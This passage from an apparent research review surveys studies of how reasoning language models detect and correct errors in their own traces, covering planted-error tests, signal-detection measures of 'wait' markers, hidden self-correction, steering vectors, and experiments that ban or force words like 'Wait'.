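Results look much better in studies that start from the corrections a model makes. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to split traces into short units and label the links between them, such as one unit following from another or correcting it. The traces came from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b working on AIME 2024, the GPQA-Diamond science questions and a set of debate topics.

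The models checked individual steps as they worked 19.1 times per trace, compared with 6.1 times for complete answers. Counts that begin at the first candidate answer miss most of these step checks. In one chemistry problem, for example, the model gave the mass of an OCH2CH3 group as "16 + 13 = 31?" and soon corrected it to 16 + 29 = 45.

Another language model then judged whether steps were logically correct. Where the reasoning model had explicitly corrected an earlier step, the judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of their replacements as correct. The replacements were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20%, compared with 5% of the originals).

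The repair formula also applies here, with a = 0.64 and f = 0.84. Even if the model damaged no correct steps, it must have repaired at least 0.20/0.36, or 56%, of the wrong steps it went back to fix. That is several times the minimum repair rates for complete answers.

The 64% is odd, however. If 64% of the originals and 84% of the replacements were correct, then both were correct in at least 48% of pairs, but two contradictory statements can't both be true. Either the "correction" label covers milder changes, such as rewording or refining a step, or the judge missed errors in the originals. The judge also flagged errors that weren't there. The researchers checked 153 steps it had marked as errors and found that 30 were not. The improvement from 64% to 84% is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

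The evidence that later steps use corrected ones is weaker, because a language model identified the links between steps by reading the text. Lee and colleagues compared these links with the influence measured by blocking attention to earlier sentences, a method Bogdan and colleagues also use. The measured influence predicted the links hardly better than picking the nearest earlier steps did. A corrected number that reappears in the next line was probably used, but a labelled link doesn't show that the earlier step caused the later one.

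The apparent conflict with Li and colleagues' results comes mostly from whether a study counts all errors or only the ones the model tried to correct. Suppose a model makes 100 wrong steps, checks 50 of them, notices 20 errors and fixes 18. The checks caught 20% of all the errors, but 18 of the 20 attempted corrections succeeded. The second figure leaves out the 80 errors that the model didn't notice. The models and tasks also differ, so the counting method may not explain all of the gap.

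Both studies found that most mistakes never reach the final answer, which helps explain how models can miss so many and still do well. In the three reasoning models, 79.6% of erroneous steps didn't feed into any final answer and 14.4% led to a wrong one. In a manual check of 30 of the unused errors, the model had switched to a different strategy in 40% of cases and explicitly corrected the error in a third. Li and colleagues found that only 6% to 14% of infeasible derivations lay on the path to the answer the model committed to. Wrong answers were much more likely to have one on their path. On PlanBench, 79% did, compared with 13% of right answers, and on the 24 Game the figures were 65% and 1%.

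### Checks that get evidence from outside

When a reasoning model checks a sum in its trace, the same network that produced the sum also judges whether it is correct. Terminal agents, which are language models that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, can instead check their work by running it. In one case, an agent wrote a script that had to wait for a database to start. Its test run failed with an error message naming a database that didn't exist, which showed that the script was using the database's address as its name.

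*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten terminal agents on the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark. Language-model judges marked the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, and whether its later checks reported a problem. Neither the agent nor the written record could settle whether the solution was wrong when the agent checked it, so the researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the computer and ran the benchmark's official grader.

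The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time. These checks detected 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents fixed 49% of those, or about 30% of all wrong first solutions. On average, accuracy rose by 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the last, compared with a few points for the mathematics models.

The detection rate isn't directly comparable with the rates for puzzles, since the models, tasks and definitions all differ. But the same asymmetry appears within this one set of agents. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when it found no problem, the solution was right only 52% of the time. The second figure is low partly because only about three in ten first solutions were right, as implied by the published rates. The checks passed 90% of the right solutions, but they also missed enough wrong ones that these made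 up about half of all passes.

The ten agents differed more in how often they fixed errors than in how often they found them. Detection rates ranged from 49% to 72%, and repair rates from 24% to 76%. Across the agents, repair rate and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98, partly because every repaired task also counts as a success.

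## Do models notice errors planted in their own traces?

When a model leaves a wrong answer in place, it may have checked badly, or the problem may be too hard for it. Repair rates for natural errors don't distinguish these explanations, so researchers plant a mistake in a trace that was going well.

### How the test works

In the invented trace about multiples of 6 and 8, a researcher could stop the model after line 4, change "200 ÷ 8 = 25" to "200 ÷ 8 = 24", and generate 100 continuations. They would also generate 100 from the unaltered text, because a model sometimes goes wrong even from a good start. If 95 of the unaltered continuations end at 50 and only 60 of the altered ones do, the planted error lowered the success rate by 35 percentage points. The problem's difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because both sets use the same problem and the model can evidently solve it. The researcher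 also knows where the mistake is and doesn't have to search the trace for it.

Researchers were planting errors in models' reasoning before today's reasoning models existed. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) cites 2023 work in which Lanham and colleagues planted mistakes in reasoning chains to see whether the conclusions stayed consistent with the steps.

As with any edit by hand, the model didn't write the planted text, so any doubt it expresses afterwards may be a response to odd text and not to a false claim. In an example from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, a different model wrote a correct next step in a trace by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The reasoning model still continued with "Wait, actually, that's correct", and then explained why.

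The other drawback is that planted mistakes are often slips such as 3 + 4 = 6, which a current model would rarely make by itself. These are probably easier to recover from than the mistakes models actually make.

### An alarm test for "wait"

Kou and colleagues test only whether a planted error makes the model write a marker. For each problem, they prepare a run of correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error, and have the model continue both. A program records whether a marker appears within two sentences. The hit rate is the share of runs with an error that are followed by a marker, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the correct runs.

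A model could get a high hit rate by writing "wait" after everything. Kou and colleagues therefore use two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [ z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate) ]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 when markers are equally common after errors and after clean steps, and it grows as the two rates separate. The criterion, c, measures how readily the model produces markers overall, and is positive when it tends to produce few and negative when it tends to produce many.

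Kou and colleagues ran the test on a version of OLMo-3 trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Before that training, "wait" followed 47.1% of errors and 19.9% of clean steps, which gives a d′ of about 0.77 and a c of about 0.46. After training, it followed 73.7% of errors and 25.4% of clean steps, which gives a d′ of about 1.29 and a c of about 0.01.

| What counts as an alarm | Stage | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | d′ | c |
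|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" only | Before | 47.1 | 19.9 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| "Wait" only | After | 73.7 | 25.4 | 1.29 | 0.01 |
| Any marker | Before | about 57 | 34.7 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Any marker | After | about 78 | 37.8 | 1.09 | −0.24 |

The two approximate hit rates follow from the published d′ and false-alarm rates.

d′ is not close to zero, as it would be if the markers were pure verbal habit. Before the main run, Kou and colleagues had predicted that reinforcement learning would weaken the link between markers and errors, but in this model it strengthened the link. The markers also often follow correct steps. If one step in ten were wrong, then out of 1,000 steps the trained model would write "wait" after 74 of the 100 wrong ones and 229 of the 900 right ones, so only about a quarter of its markers would follow an error.

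Reinforcement learning changed sensitivity to planted errors much less in two OLMo-3 models that had first learned from written examples of reasoning. Sensitivity rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the smaller model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the larger one.

The test stops two sentences after the error, so it doesn't show whether the model corrected it. It also doesn't include a copy of the trace with a surprising but correct number, which would help show whether the model was responding to the error or to surprise.

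### Right answers from wrong traces

A model can also recover from a planted error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B and three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. For each question in GSM8K and MATH-500, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a trace that stopped at an arithmetic error. The tested models continued from there, so they had not written the error or the text before it.

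One question was the duck-egg problem, whose answer is $18. GPT-5's opening gave the sum of the 3 eggs the owner eats and the 4 she bakes with as 6. R1-32B continued from that figure, calculated that 10 eggs were left over, and ended its trace at $20. In its written answer after the trace, it added 3 and 4 again, got 7, and gave $18, but it didn't mention a mistake in either the trace or the answer.

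Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. On GSM8K, the three R1 models did it in 55% to 77% of cases and corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. On MATH-500, they did it in 41% to 58% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH-500 cases. Its hidden self-correction rates were 20.1% and 10.8%, although an appendix gives the second figure as 5.8%.

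In a silent recovery, the answer can't have depended on the planted sum or the lines that followed from it, since an answer copied from the trace would have been $20. The model may instead have remembered the answer from training, solved the problem again from the question, or reworked the figures in the trace.

To test for memorization, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K questions with new names and numbers. In other variations of the original test, they made the model answer immediately after the planted error, hid the question so that only the faulty trace remained, or began the written answer with "Based on my thinking above,". The table shows the share of GSM8K cases in which the trace was wrong but the answer was right.

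| Model | Standard test (%) | New problems (%) | Immediate answer (%) | Question hidden (%) | "Based on my thinking" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 48.7 | 80.5 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| R1-8B | 55.1 | 68.5 | 67.3 | 41.4 | 31.6 |
| R1-14B | 77.4 | 71.2 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| R1-32B | 74.0 | 71.6 | 80.1 | 66.8 | 62.6 |

The new problems make memory an unlikely explanation. Phan and colleagues also conclude from the last two columns that the models aren't just ignoring the trace and solving the problem again. When the question is hidden, the models must use something from the trace, because they have nothing else to work from. But in the duck example, the faulty trace still contains the 16 eggs, the 3, the 4 and the $2 price, and the model's written answer redoes the addition with those numbers. So the models may take the inputs from the trace but recompute the results.

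The last column also shows that reliance on the trace can change. In the R1 models, starting the answer with "Based on my thinking above," cut silent recovery by 11 to 24 points, so the answers followed the faulty reasoning more often.

Continuing to think after the error lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K but raised it on the harder MATH-500 problems. On GSM8K, the model got 80.5% of the questions right when it had to answer immediately after the error, and about 63% when it could continue its trace, counting open and silent corrections together. On MATH-500, it got about 8% right when it answered immediately and more than 80% with further thinking.

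In another version of the duck example, the researchers added one "Wait" to the trace. R1-32B continued that the result didn't seem right and that it would double-check, but it repeated that the owner uses 6 eggs and sells 10, and confirmed the incorrect $20. In the written answer, it recalculated without calling this a check and got the correct $18.

Silent recovery is much rarer when models make their own mistakes. At most 1.9% of unaltered traces reached a wrong conclusion but were followed by a right answer. Most unaltered traces reached the right conclusion, so a fairer comparison counts only those that didn't. For R1-8B on GSM8K, 17.5% of traces reached a wrong conclusion, and about 11% of those led to a right answer. That 11% was the highest rate for any model on either benchmark, but it is still far below the rates for planted errors. Redoing the sum removes a planted error, but a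 model that redoes its own faulty reasoning will often repeat the mistake.

### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also looked for an internal signal behind these recoveries. For each of 1,000 GSM8K training questions, they compared a run with a correct trace to one that had silently recovered from a planted error. They averaged the activations over the words of each written answer, then subtracted the average for the correct-trace runs from the average for the recovered runs. They call the difference the critique vector.

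The words closest to the vector included "Wait" and "however" for R1-32B, and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B. Adding the vector during generation made the models slightly better at finding the first wrong step in someone else's solution. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions that people have checked step by step, adding it raised every model's accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 points, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points. The vector for the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. The first vector had its largest effect on the planted errors, where adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90% and subtracting it lowered accuracy to slightly above 50%.

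The effect was small on unaltered benchmarks. Across four models and four benchmarks, adding the vector raised accuracy in seven of the 16 comparisons, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in seven. One of the largest gains was Qwen3-4B's rise from 57.7% to 62.9% on GSM8K, but that baseline is oddly low, because figures elsewhere in the paper come to 96% for the same model's unaltered GSM8K answers.

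It is also uncertain what the vector represents. A probe could tell recovered runs from normal ones almost perfectly, but only the recovered runs followed a faulty trace, so the probe could have been detecting the faulty text. Phan and colleagues tested this by applying the same probe to runs that had not recovered from a faulty trace. In the standard test, it classified about two thirds of them as recovered, compared with at least 98.6% of the runs that had recovered. A probe that detected only recovery would have classified hardly any of the unrecovered runs as recovered, and one that detected only faulty text would have classified nearly all of them that way, so this probe seems to respond to both.

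A new probe trained only on runs with planted errors separated recovered from unrecovered runs well. This doesn't show that the model detected the error before fixing it, because the activations come from the written answer, where the recovered runs already contain the right sum and the others a wrong one. The probe's vector could represent "this contradicts an earlier line" just as well as "there is a mistake to look for".

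In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe that predicted whether a trace was correct with an AUROC of 0.95, meaning it ranked a random correct trace above a random wrong one 95% of the time. The models' stated confidence hardly differed, at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. But Yuan and colleagues could not use the probe's signal to correct the errors it detected. This need not contradict Phan and colleagues, whose large gains were on planted errors.

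### Which mistakes models recover from

The alarm test and the duck example both use arithmetic errors, which are among the easiest for reasoning models to find. Von Recum and colleagues asked models to name the first wrong step in written solutions to several kinds of puzzle. QwQ-32B succeeded on 90% of the arithmetic problems and 95% of the problems about tracking objects as people swap them, but on only 67% of the logical deductions and 53% of the word-sorting tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 78%, 87%, 25% and 29% on the same tasks, in the same order.

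Their main experiment planted text partway through a model's own correct trace. They used 600 olympiad mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every one of their nine open-weight models had solved. They cut each trace at one of five points, made one of seven edits, and sampled eight continuations. A model counted as having recovered if at least five of the eight were right. The edits were:

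- a wrong reasoning step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic
- a random paragraph from Wikipedia
- random characters scattered through the last step
- a correct step by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole trace so far

Most models recovered from nearly all the edits. Edits near the start of the trace did more damage than later ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. Recovery depended much more on which model continued the trace than on which had written it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% to 99% of problems whichever of three models had written the trace, and the smallest model recovered on 65% to 67%. So a trace in another model's style didn't by itself make recovery much harder.

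The high recovery rate for wrong steps may be inflated, because at least one of those steps wasn't wrong. The problem was to find a two-digit number for which putting a 5 in front gives 12 less than nine times the number, and the planted "wrong" step only restates this condition. A language model wrote the planted steps, and it may have failed to introduce an error in other cases too.

After most edits, the share of sentences in which the models expressed doubt rose from its usual 15% or so, then returned to normal within about five sentences. It rose most after noise and misleading text. Paraphrasing, which removed phrases such as "let me see" from the existing trace, lowered the share to about 8% in the sentences that followed. It also caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is a central part of recovery. However, the paraphrased traces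 were also 22% to 62% shorter than the originals in seven of the nine models, so the models may have done worse because they did less work of every kind.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found much worse recovery with a harsher test. It put the unhelpful text at the start of the trace, so the model had no correct work of its own to return to. The text was empty rambling, a trace for a completely different question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the question, or a full solution to the right question with a wrong answer. An altered version might ask for the value of a polynomial at 6 instead of 8, which resembles an error in copying the question. The models were DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the questions covered mathematics, science and coding.

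Accuracy fell with every kind of planted text, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. When Yang and colleagues showed the models the same text separately and asked whether it addressed the question, the larger models nearly always recognized that the irrelevant traces did not. They still tended to continue from irrelevant text when it appeared in their own trace. Larger models even did worse than smaller ones after a short irrelevant opening.

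The researchers read 30 failures and 30 successes by the 70-billion-parameter model after such an opening. In 29 of the failures, the model stopped at least once to reconsider, but it only checked details of the wrong problem. In 16 of the successes, it realised partway through that it was answering the wrong question. In nine others, it returned to the right question only in the written answer, which is another form of silent recovery, and the remaining five were lucky guesses.

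The two studies probably got such different results because they left different amounts of correct work in the trace. Von Recum and colleagues mostly changed one step and kept the earlier ones, and they used only problems that every model had solved. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the planted text was the only reasoning available, and sometimes it was a complete solution with a wrong conclusion. This explanation fits the finding that early edits do the most harm.

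### The same error from the user or the model

The models Yang and colleagues tested recognised bad reasoning more easily when asked about it than when it appeared in their own trace. Tsui measured a related gap. He asked a model "What is 1 + 1?" and started its reply with "The answer is 3". The model ended its reply there, but it pointed out the mistake when the same words were in the user's message.

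Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's identical error)

The blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy when an error is in the model's own reply instead of the user's message, so a fall from 90% to 45% is a blind spot of 50%. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The tests included 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 solutions with real errors made by language models.

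Reasoning models had a much smaller blind spot, and some had none. The table compares two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with ordinary chat models of the same size and family. A negative figure means the model did better with errors in its own reply.

| Model | Trivial questions (%) | GSM8K with planted errors (%) | Real model errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 82.9 | 97.1 | 88.9 |
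| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.0 | 13.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 45.8 | 68.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 11.3 | −3.1 | −5.0 |

A model with almost no blind spot can still often fail to reach the right answer. On the real model errors, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer 49.1% of the time when the user made the error and 48.9% when the error was in its own reply.

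Tsui links the gap to training data. Ordinary examples of good answers almost never include a mistake and its correction, while traces from reasoning models are full of corrections. When he fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces, its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of those traces weren't about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics problems, which suggests that it learned when to correct itself rather than new mathematics.

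In two smaller models, Tsui found an activation direction that separated errors in the user's message from errors in the model's reply. Steering along it made the models correct more of their own errors. The direction may represent whose error it is, or it may represent whether the model needs to start a new reply, as it does after an error in the user's message, or has already written what looks like a finished answer. Tsui notes that his design can't separate these two explanations. Putting "Wait" after the error also reduced the blind spot, by 89.3%, but hardly moved the activations along this direction, so at least two mechanisms seem to be involved.

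*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) builds on these results by examining why producing a token makes a model less likely to detect an error in it. The gap is much smaller, though, for errors that models make on their own than for planted ones. Tsui collected mistakes that models made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a minimum because it counts only errors that the models demonstrably could have caught. The rest may include mistakes that the models didn't know enough to recognise, whoever made them.

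## What happens when words like "Wait" are banned or forced?

Besides planting errors in the text a model reads, researchers can change what it writes next by banning "Wait" throughout the trace or inserting it where the model would have stopped. If the checks that follow such words never affected the answer, banning the words would shorten traces without changing accuracy.

### How the two interventions work

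To choose the next token, the network gives every token v in its vocabulary a score, z(v), called a logit. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

To ban a token such as "Wait", researchers set its score to minus infinity before sampling. The softmax then gives that token a probability of 0 and scales up the probabilities of the others by the same factor.

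Suppose that after "So the answer is 40" in the invented trace, the model gives "Wait" a probability of 60%, "Therefore" 30% and "Let" 10%. Banning "Wait" raises "Therefore" to 75% and "Let" to 25%. The model might then go straight to its conclusion, or it might write "Let me check that sum", so banning the word may not prevent the check.

Some markers, such as "Alternatively", consist of several tokens. A program can ban such a marker by blocking its last token whenever the model has just written the earlier ones.

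When the model writes the marker that ends its reasoning, the program can force it to continue by replacing the marker with "Wait". The model then carries on as if it had written the word itself. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced this method, which they called budget forcing, in January 2025 with s1, a model fine-tuned on only about 1,000 reasoning traces.

### An outright ban

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tested a ban they call NoWait. They ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and collected the words it used most often at the breaks between passages. Their final list has 17 entries, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "however", "check", "verify" and "now". They banned every token containing one of these words, except accidental matches such as "Ohio" for "oh".

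The table shows accuracy before and after the ban for three models trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AMC 2023 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Cut in length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 16–31 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23–28 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 13–16 |

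Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four. Most of these changes are too small to interpret. Each year's AIME benchmark has 30 problems, so five runs give 150 attempts, and a change of two percentage points is three attempts.

The token limit may also have made the ban look more effective. Wang and colleagues marked a trace wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens without finishing. QwQ-32B averaged about 15,000 tokens on AIME 2025, so some of its traces probably reached that limit. A ban that shortens traces would turn a few of them into correct answers even if it didn't improve the reasoning.

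Banning these words lowered accuracy more consistently on questions about images. Wang and colleagues tested two models on four image benchmarks, and accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 7.3 points. Kimi-VL had the largest drop, on EMMA-mini, where its traces became 60% shorter and it gave about a fifth fewer correct answers.

### Checking without the marker

The ban didn't stop the models from checking. Wang and colleagues compare two traces by Qwen3-32B on one AMC problem. Without the ban, the model derived essentially the same algebra five times. With it, the model derived the algebra once, discarded a root that didn't fit, and checked its solution in both original equations. This is a single chosen example, but in it the ban removed repeated checks and left a useful one.

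Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, measured how often this happens in two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They suppressed a longer list of words, either by banning the tokens or by adding a prompt instruction to use formal language and avoid the listed words. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each response still contained any checking or reconsidering.

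Almost all of the 7-billion-parameter model's reflective responses to the GSM8K word problems stayed reflective under the token ban. In one trace, the model wrote that there must be a mistake in its understanding, reread the problem and changed 170 to 350, all without a banned word. On the same benchmark, the instruction made many reflective responses non-reflective. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.5% under the ban and to 87.7% under the instruction. So accuracy fell further when more of the checking disappeared, although the instruction also changed the style of everything else the model wrote.

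Yu and colleagues often found that banning these words helped on harder problems, but they stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. The ban raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 21.6% to 23.4%. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the same model scores about 51% and uses nearly 14,000 tokens on average. Most of its traces probably never finished under the 4,096-token limit, so anything that shortened them would have looked like an improvement.

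### Blocking only the hesitant "Wait"

Banning every "Wait" removes both useful and useless ones. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to separate them using the model's own probabilities. In traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, they looked for "self-affirmation reflections", which only affirm earlier text. The first word of these reflections usually had a lower probability than the first word of other reflections. When they resampled from the start of a self-affirmation reflection, the model sometimes reflected again and sometimes continued the solution. At the start of a reflection of another kind, all eight of the most likely first words led to more reflection.

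One rule bans "wait" only when the model gives it a probability below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, traces from five models became 0.6% to 6.5% shorter, and each model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +1.5 points. With a threshold of 0.9, traces became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter, and average accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.1 points for all five models.

The two groups of reflections overlap, so any threshold also blocks some checks that would have found an error. Liu and colleagues argue that a necessary reflection can still begin with another likely word. That could explain why the loss is small at low thresholds, but the loss would also be small if the blocked reflections had been useless.

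### Are distilled models more dependent on the words?

Wang and colleagues found that their ban hurt three smaller Qwen3 models, distilled from a stronger model's output, much more than it hurt Qwen3-32B. The gap was small on AMC 2023, but the distilled models lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models have learned to reason through a fixed textual structure, which breaks down when its keywords are removed.

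Size could explain the result equally well, because the distilled models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the other had 32 billion. In Liu and colleagues' results at the 0.9 threshold, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters lost 4.1 points on AIME 2024, while QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, which are the same size, each lost 1.6. That agrees with Wang and colleagues, although the gap is only about six attempts out of 240.

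Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, seem to have found the reverse. For each model, they identified the words that were more likely to open a passage in wrong traces than in right ones, then suppressed them. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500 fell by 3.7 points for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and 4.6 for QwQ-32B. But they suppressed "Wait", "Alternatively", "But", "In" and "If" in the distilled model, and "This", "If", "In", "The" and "Alternatively" in QwQ-32B. Losing "The" at the start of a passage could hurt a model without affecting its checks, so this test can't show which kind of training makes a model more dependent on markers.

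### Skipping checks that rarely pay

Long and colleagues try to predict whether a recheck will be useful before the model carries it out. As the model works on a new problem, a small classifier looks for sentences that begin a recheck. A keyword search then goes through the roughly 10,000 rechecks that GPT-5 had labelled and finds the 30 with the most similar surrounding mathematics. If more than 80% of those were labelled unnecessary, the program inserts a sentence telling the model that the result needs no further checking and that it should proceed.

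The wording of this sentence matters. After the weaker "No need to check", models sometimes immediately started another check, and could do so several times in a row. To prevent these loops, Long and colleagues had to switch off the classifier for three steps after each interruption.

They compared this selective method with interrupting every recheck, averaging over five mathematics benchmarks.

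| Model | No intervention (%) | Every recheck interrupted (%) | Selective (%) | Tokens saved, every / selective (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 11.4 / 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 11.0 / 7.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9 | 81.2 | 83.5 | 12.7 / 8.9 |

The paper's headline saving of up to 20.3% came from interrupting every recheck Qwen3-8B began on MATH-500. The selective method saved at most 16.8%, on the same benchmark.

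Interrupting every recheck lowered accuracy in all three models. Letting some rechecks continue recovered 1.6 to 2.3 points and used only 3 or 4 percentage points more tokens. So a minority of rechecks seem to provide most of the benefit, and past results help identify them. The small gains over no intervention are more likely to be noise. The inserted sentence removes a check and also states that the model's result is right.

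Kang and colleagues intervene later, after the first candidate answer. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reads each new sentence and stops the trace when it finds an answer to the question. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and its traces became 29.9% shorter. This 3.8-point loss in accuracy is close to the 3.5 points that the text after the first answer added in their earlier count.

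A second classifier reduces the loss. It reads only the question and predicts whether a trace would contain a correction. If it predicts one, the program lets the model continue to its third candidate answer. This version used 24.5% fewer tokens and lost 2.9 points on average, but it lost 5.0 points on AIME 2025. Across stricter and looser settings, results ranged from 12.0% fewer tokens with a loss of about one point to 40.7% fewer with a loss of about eight.

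### Where the losses fall

Averages over several benchmarks can hide drops in accuracy on difficult problems. The table gives the change on AIME 2024 and on the easier MATH-500.

| Intervention | Model | AIME 2024 (points) | MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" banned below 0.9 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −3.4 | −1.1 |
| "Wait" banned below 0.9 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −3.7 | +1.0 |
| "Wait" banned below 0.9 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −4.1 | 0.0 |
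| "Wait" banned below 0.9 | QwQ-32B | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| "Wait" banned below 0.9 | Qwen3-32B | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Every recheck interrupted | Qwen3-8B | −4.0 | −0.6 |
| Every recheck interrupted | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.8 | −3.4 |
| Every recheck interrupted | QwQ-32B | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Stopped at first answer | Qwen3-8B | −4.2 | −3.0 |

The loss is larger on AIME 2024 in seven of the nine rows. The two exceptions, both from Long and colleagues, lost about 4 points on AIME 2025. None of the AIME losses is large by itself (each of Liu and colleagues' five is between 4 and 10 attempts out of 240), but all nine are in the same direction.

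Percentage points also understate the damage on an easy benchmark, because a model that is nearly always right has few points to lose. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell only from 97.4% to 94.4%, but its wrong answers more than doubled, from 13 to 28 out of 500. On AIME 2024, wrong answers rose by about a quarter. The text after the first answer is therefore useful on easy problems too, for users who care about rare failures.

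A ban that barely lowers accuracy is therefore weak evidence that checks have no effect. Many checks continue in other words, and shorter traces are less likely to hit token limits. When researchers interrupt the checks directly or cut off the text after an answer, accuracy usually falls, most often by one to four points. This drop is small for the number of tokens involved, but it is about what one would expect if most checks confirm right answers and a few correct wrong ones.

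### Adding a "Wait"

Forcing a "Wait" tests whether the word can start useful work that the model wouldn't otherwise have done. Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or a neutral "Next," after correct steps. In OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning, the model changed a value about as often after either word (a difference of −1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to 2.0). But the text after "Wait," sounded more like reconsideration, with one automated judge labelling it as revision 15.3 points more often and another 6.2 points more often.

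Since the steps were correct, leaving the numbers alone was the right response. In Tsui's experiment, the model's own reply contained an error, and adding "Wait" after it removed most of the self-correction blind spot, mainly in models without reasoning training. The two experiments suggest that the word helps when there is an error the model can recognise and does little when there isn't. However, they used different models, and neither tested repeated forcing.

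Hwang and colleagues' analysis of ordinary traces suggests why forcing "Wait" might help some models more than others. They cut traces off at successive points, measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer at each one, and found where it jumped the most. They compared s1.1-32B, a version of s1 trained on about 1,000 traces by DeepSeek-R1, with the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size, which was trained on about 800,000 examples. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote about one and a half times as many "Wait"s as the distilled model. But the distilled model's "Wait"s were about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points, and only 1.6% of s1.1-32B's "Wait"s brought the probability close to 100%.

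From this evidence, Hwang and colleagues suggest that budget forcing works by giving a model like s1 more attempts, until one succeeds. If so, each further "Wait" would help less, because the remaining problems are the ones on which earlier attempts failed. They didn't test this by adding or removing individual words, and their counts show only correlations. Failing traces already contain more "Wait"s, presumably because a stuck model writes it more often. In the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, the average probability of "Wait" at the start of a passage was 25.8% in wrong traces and 15.4% in right ones.

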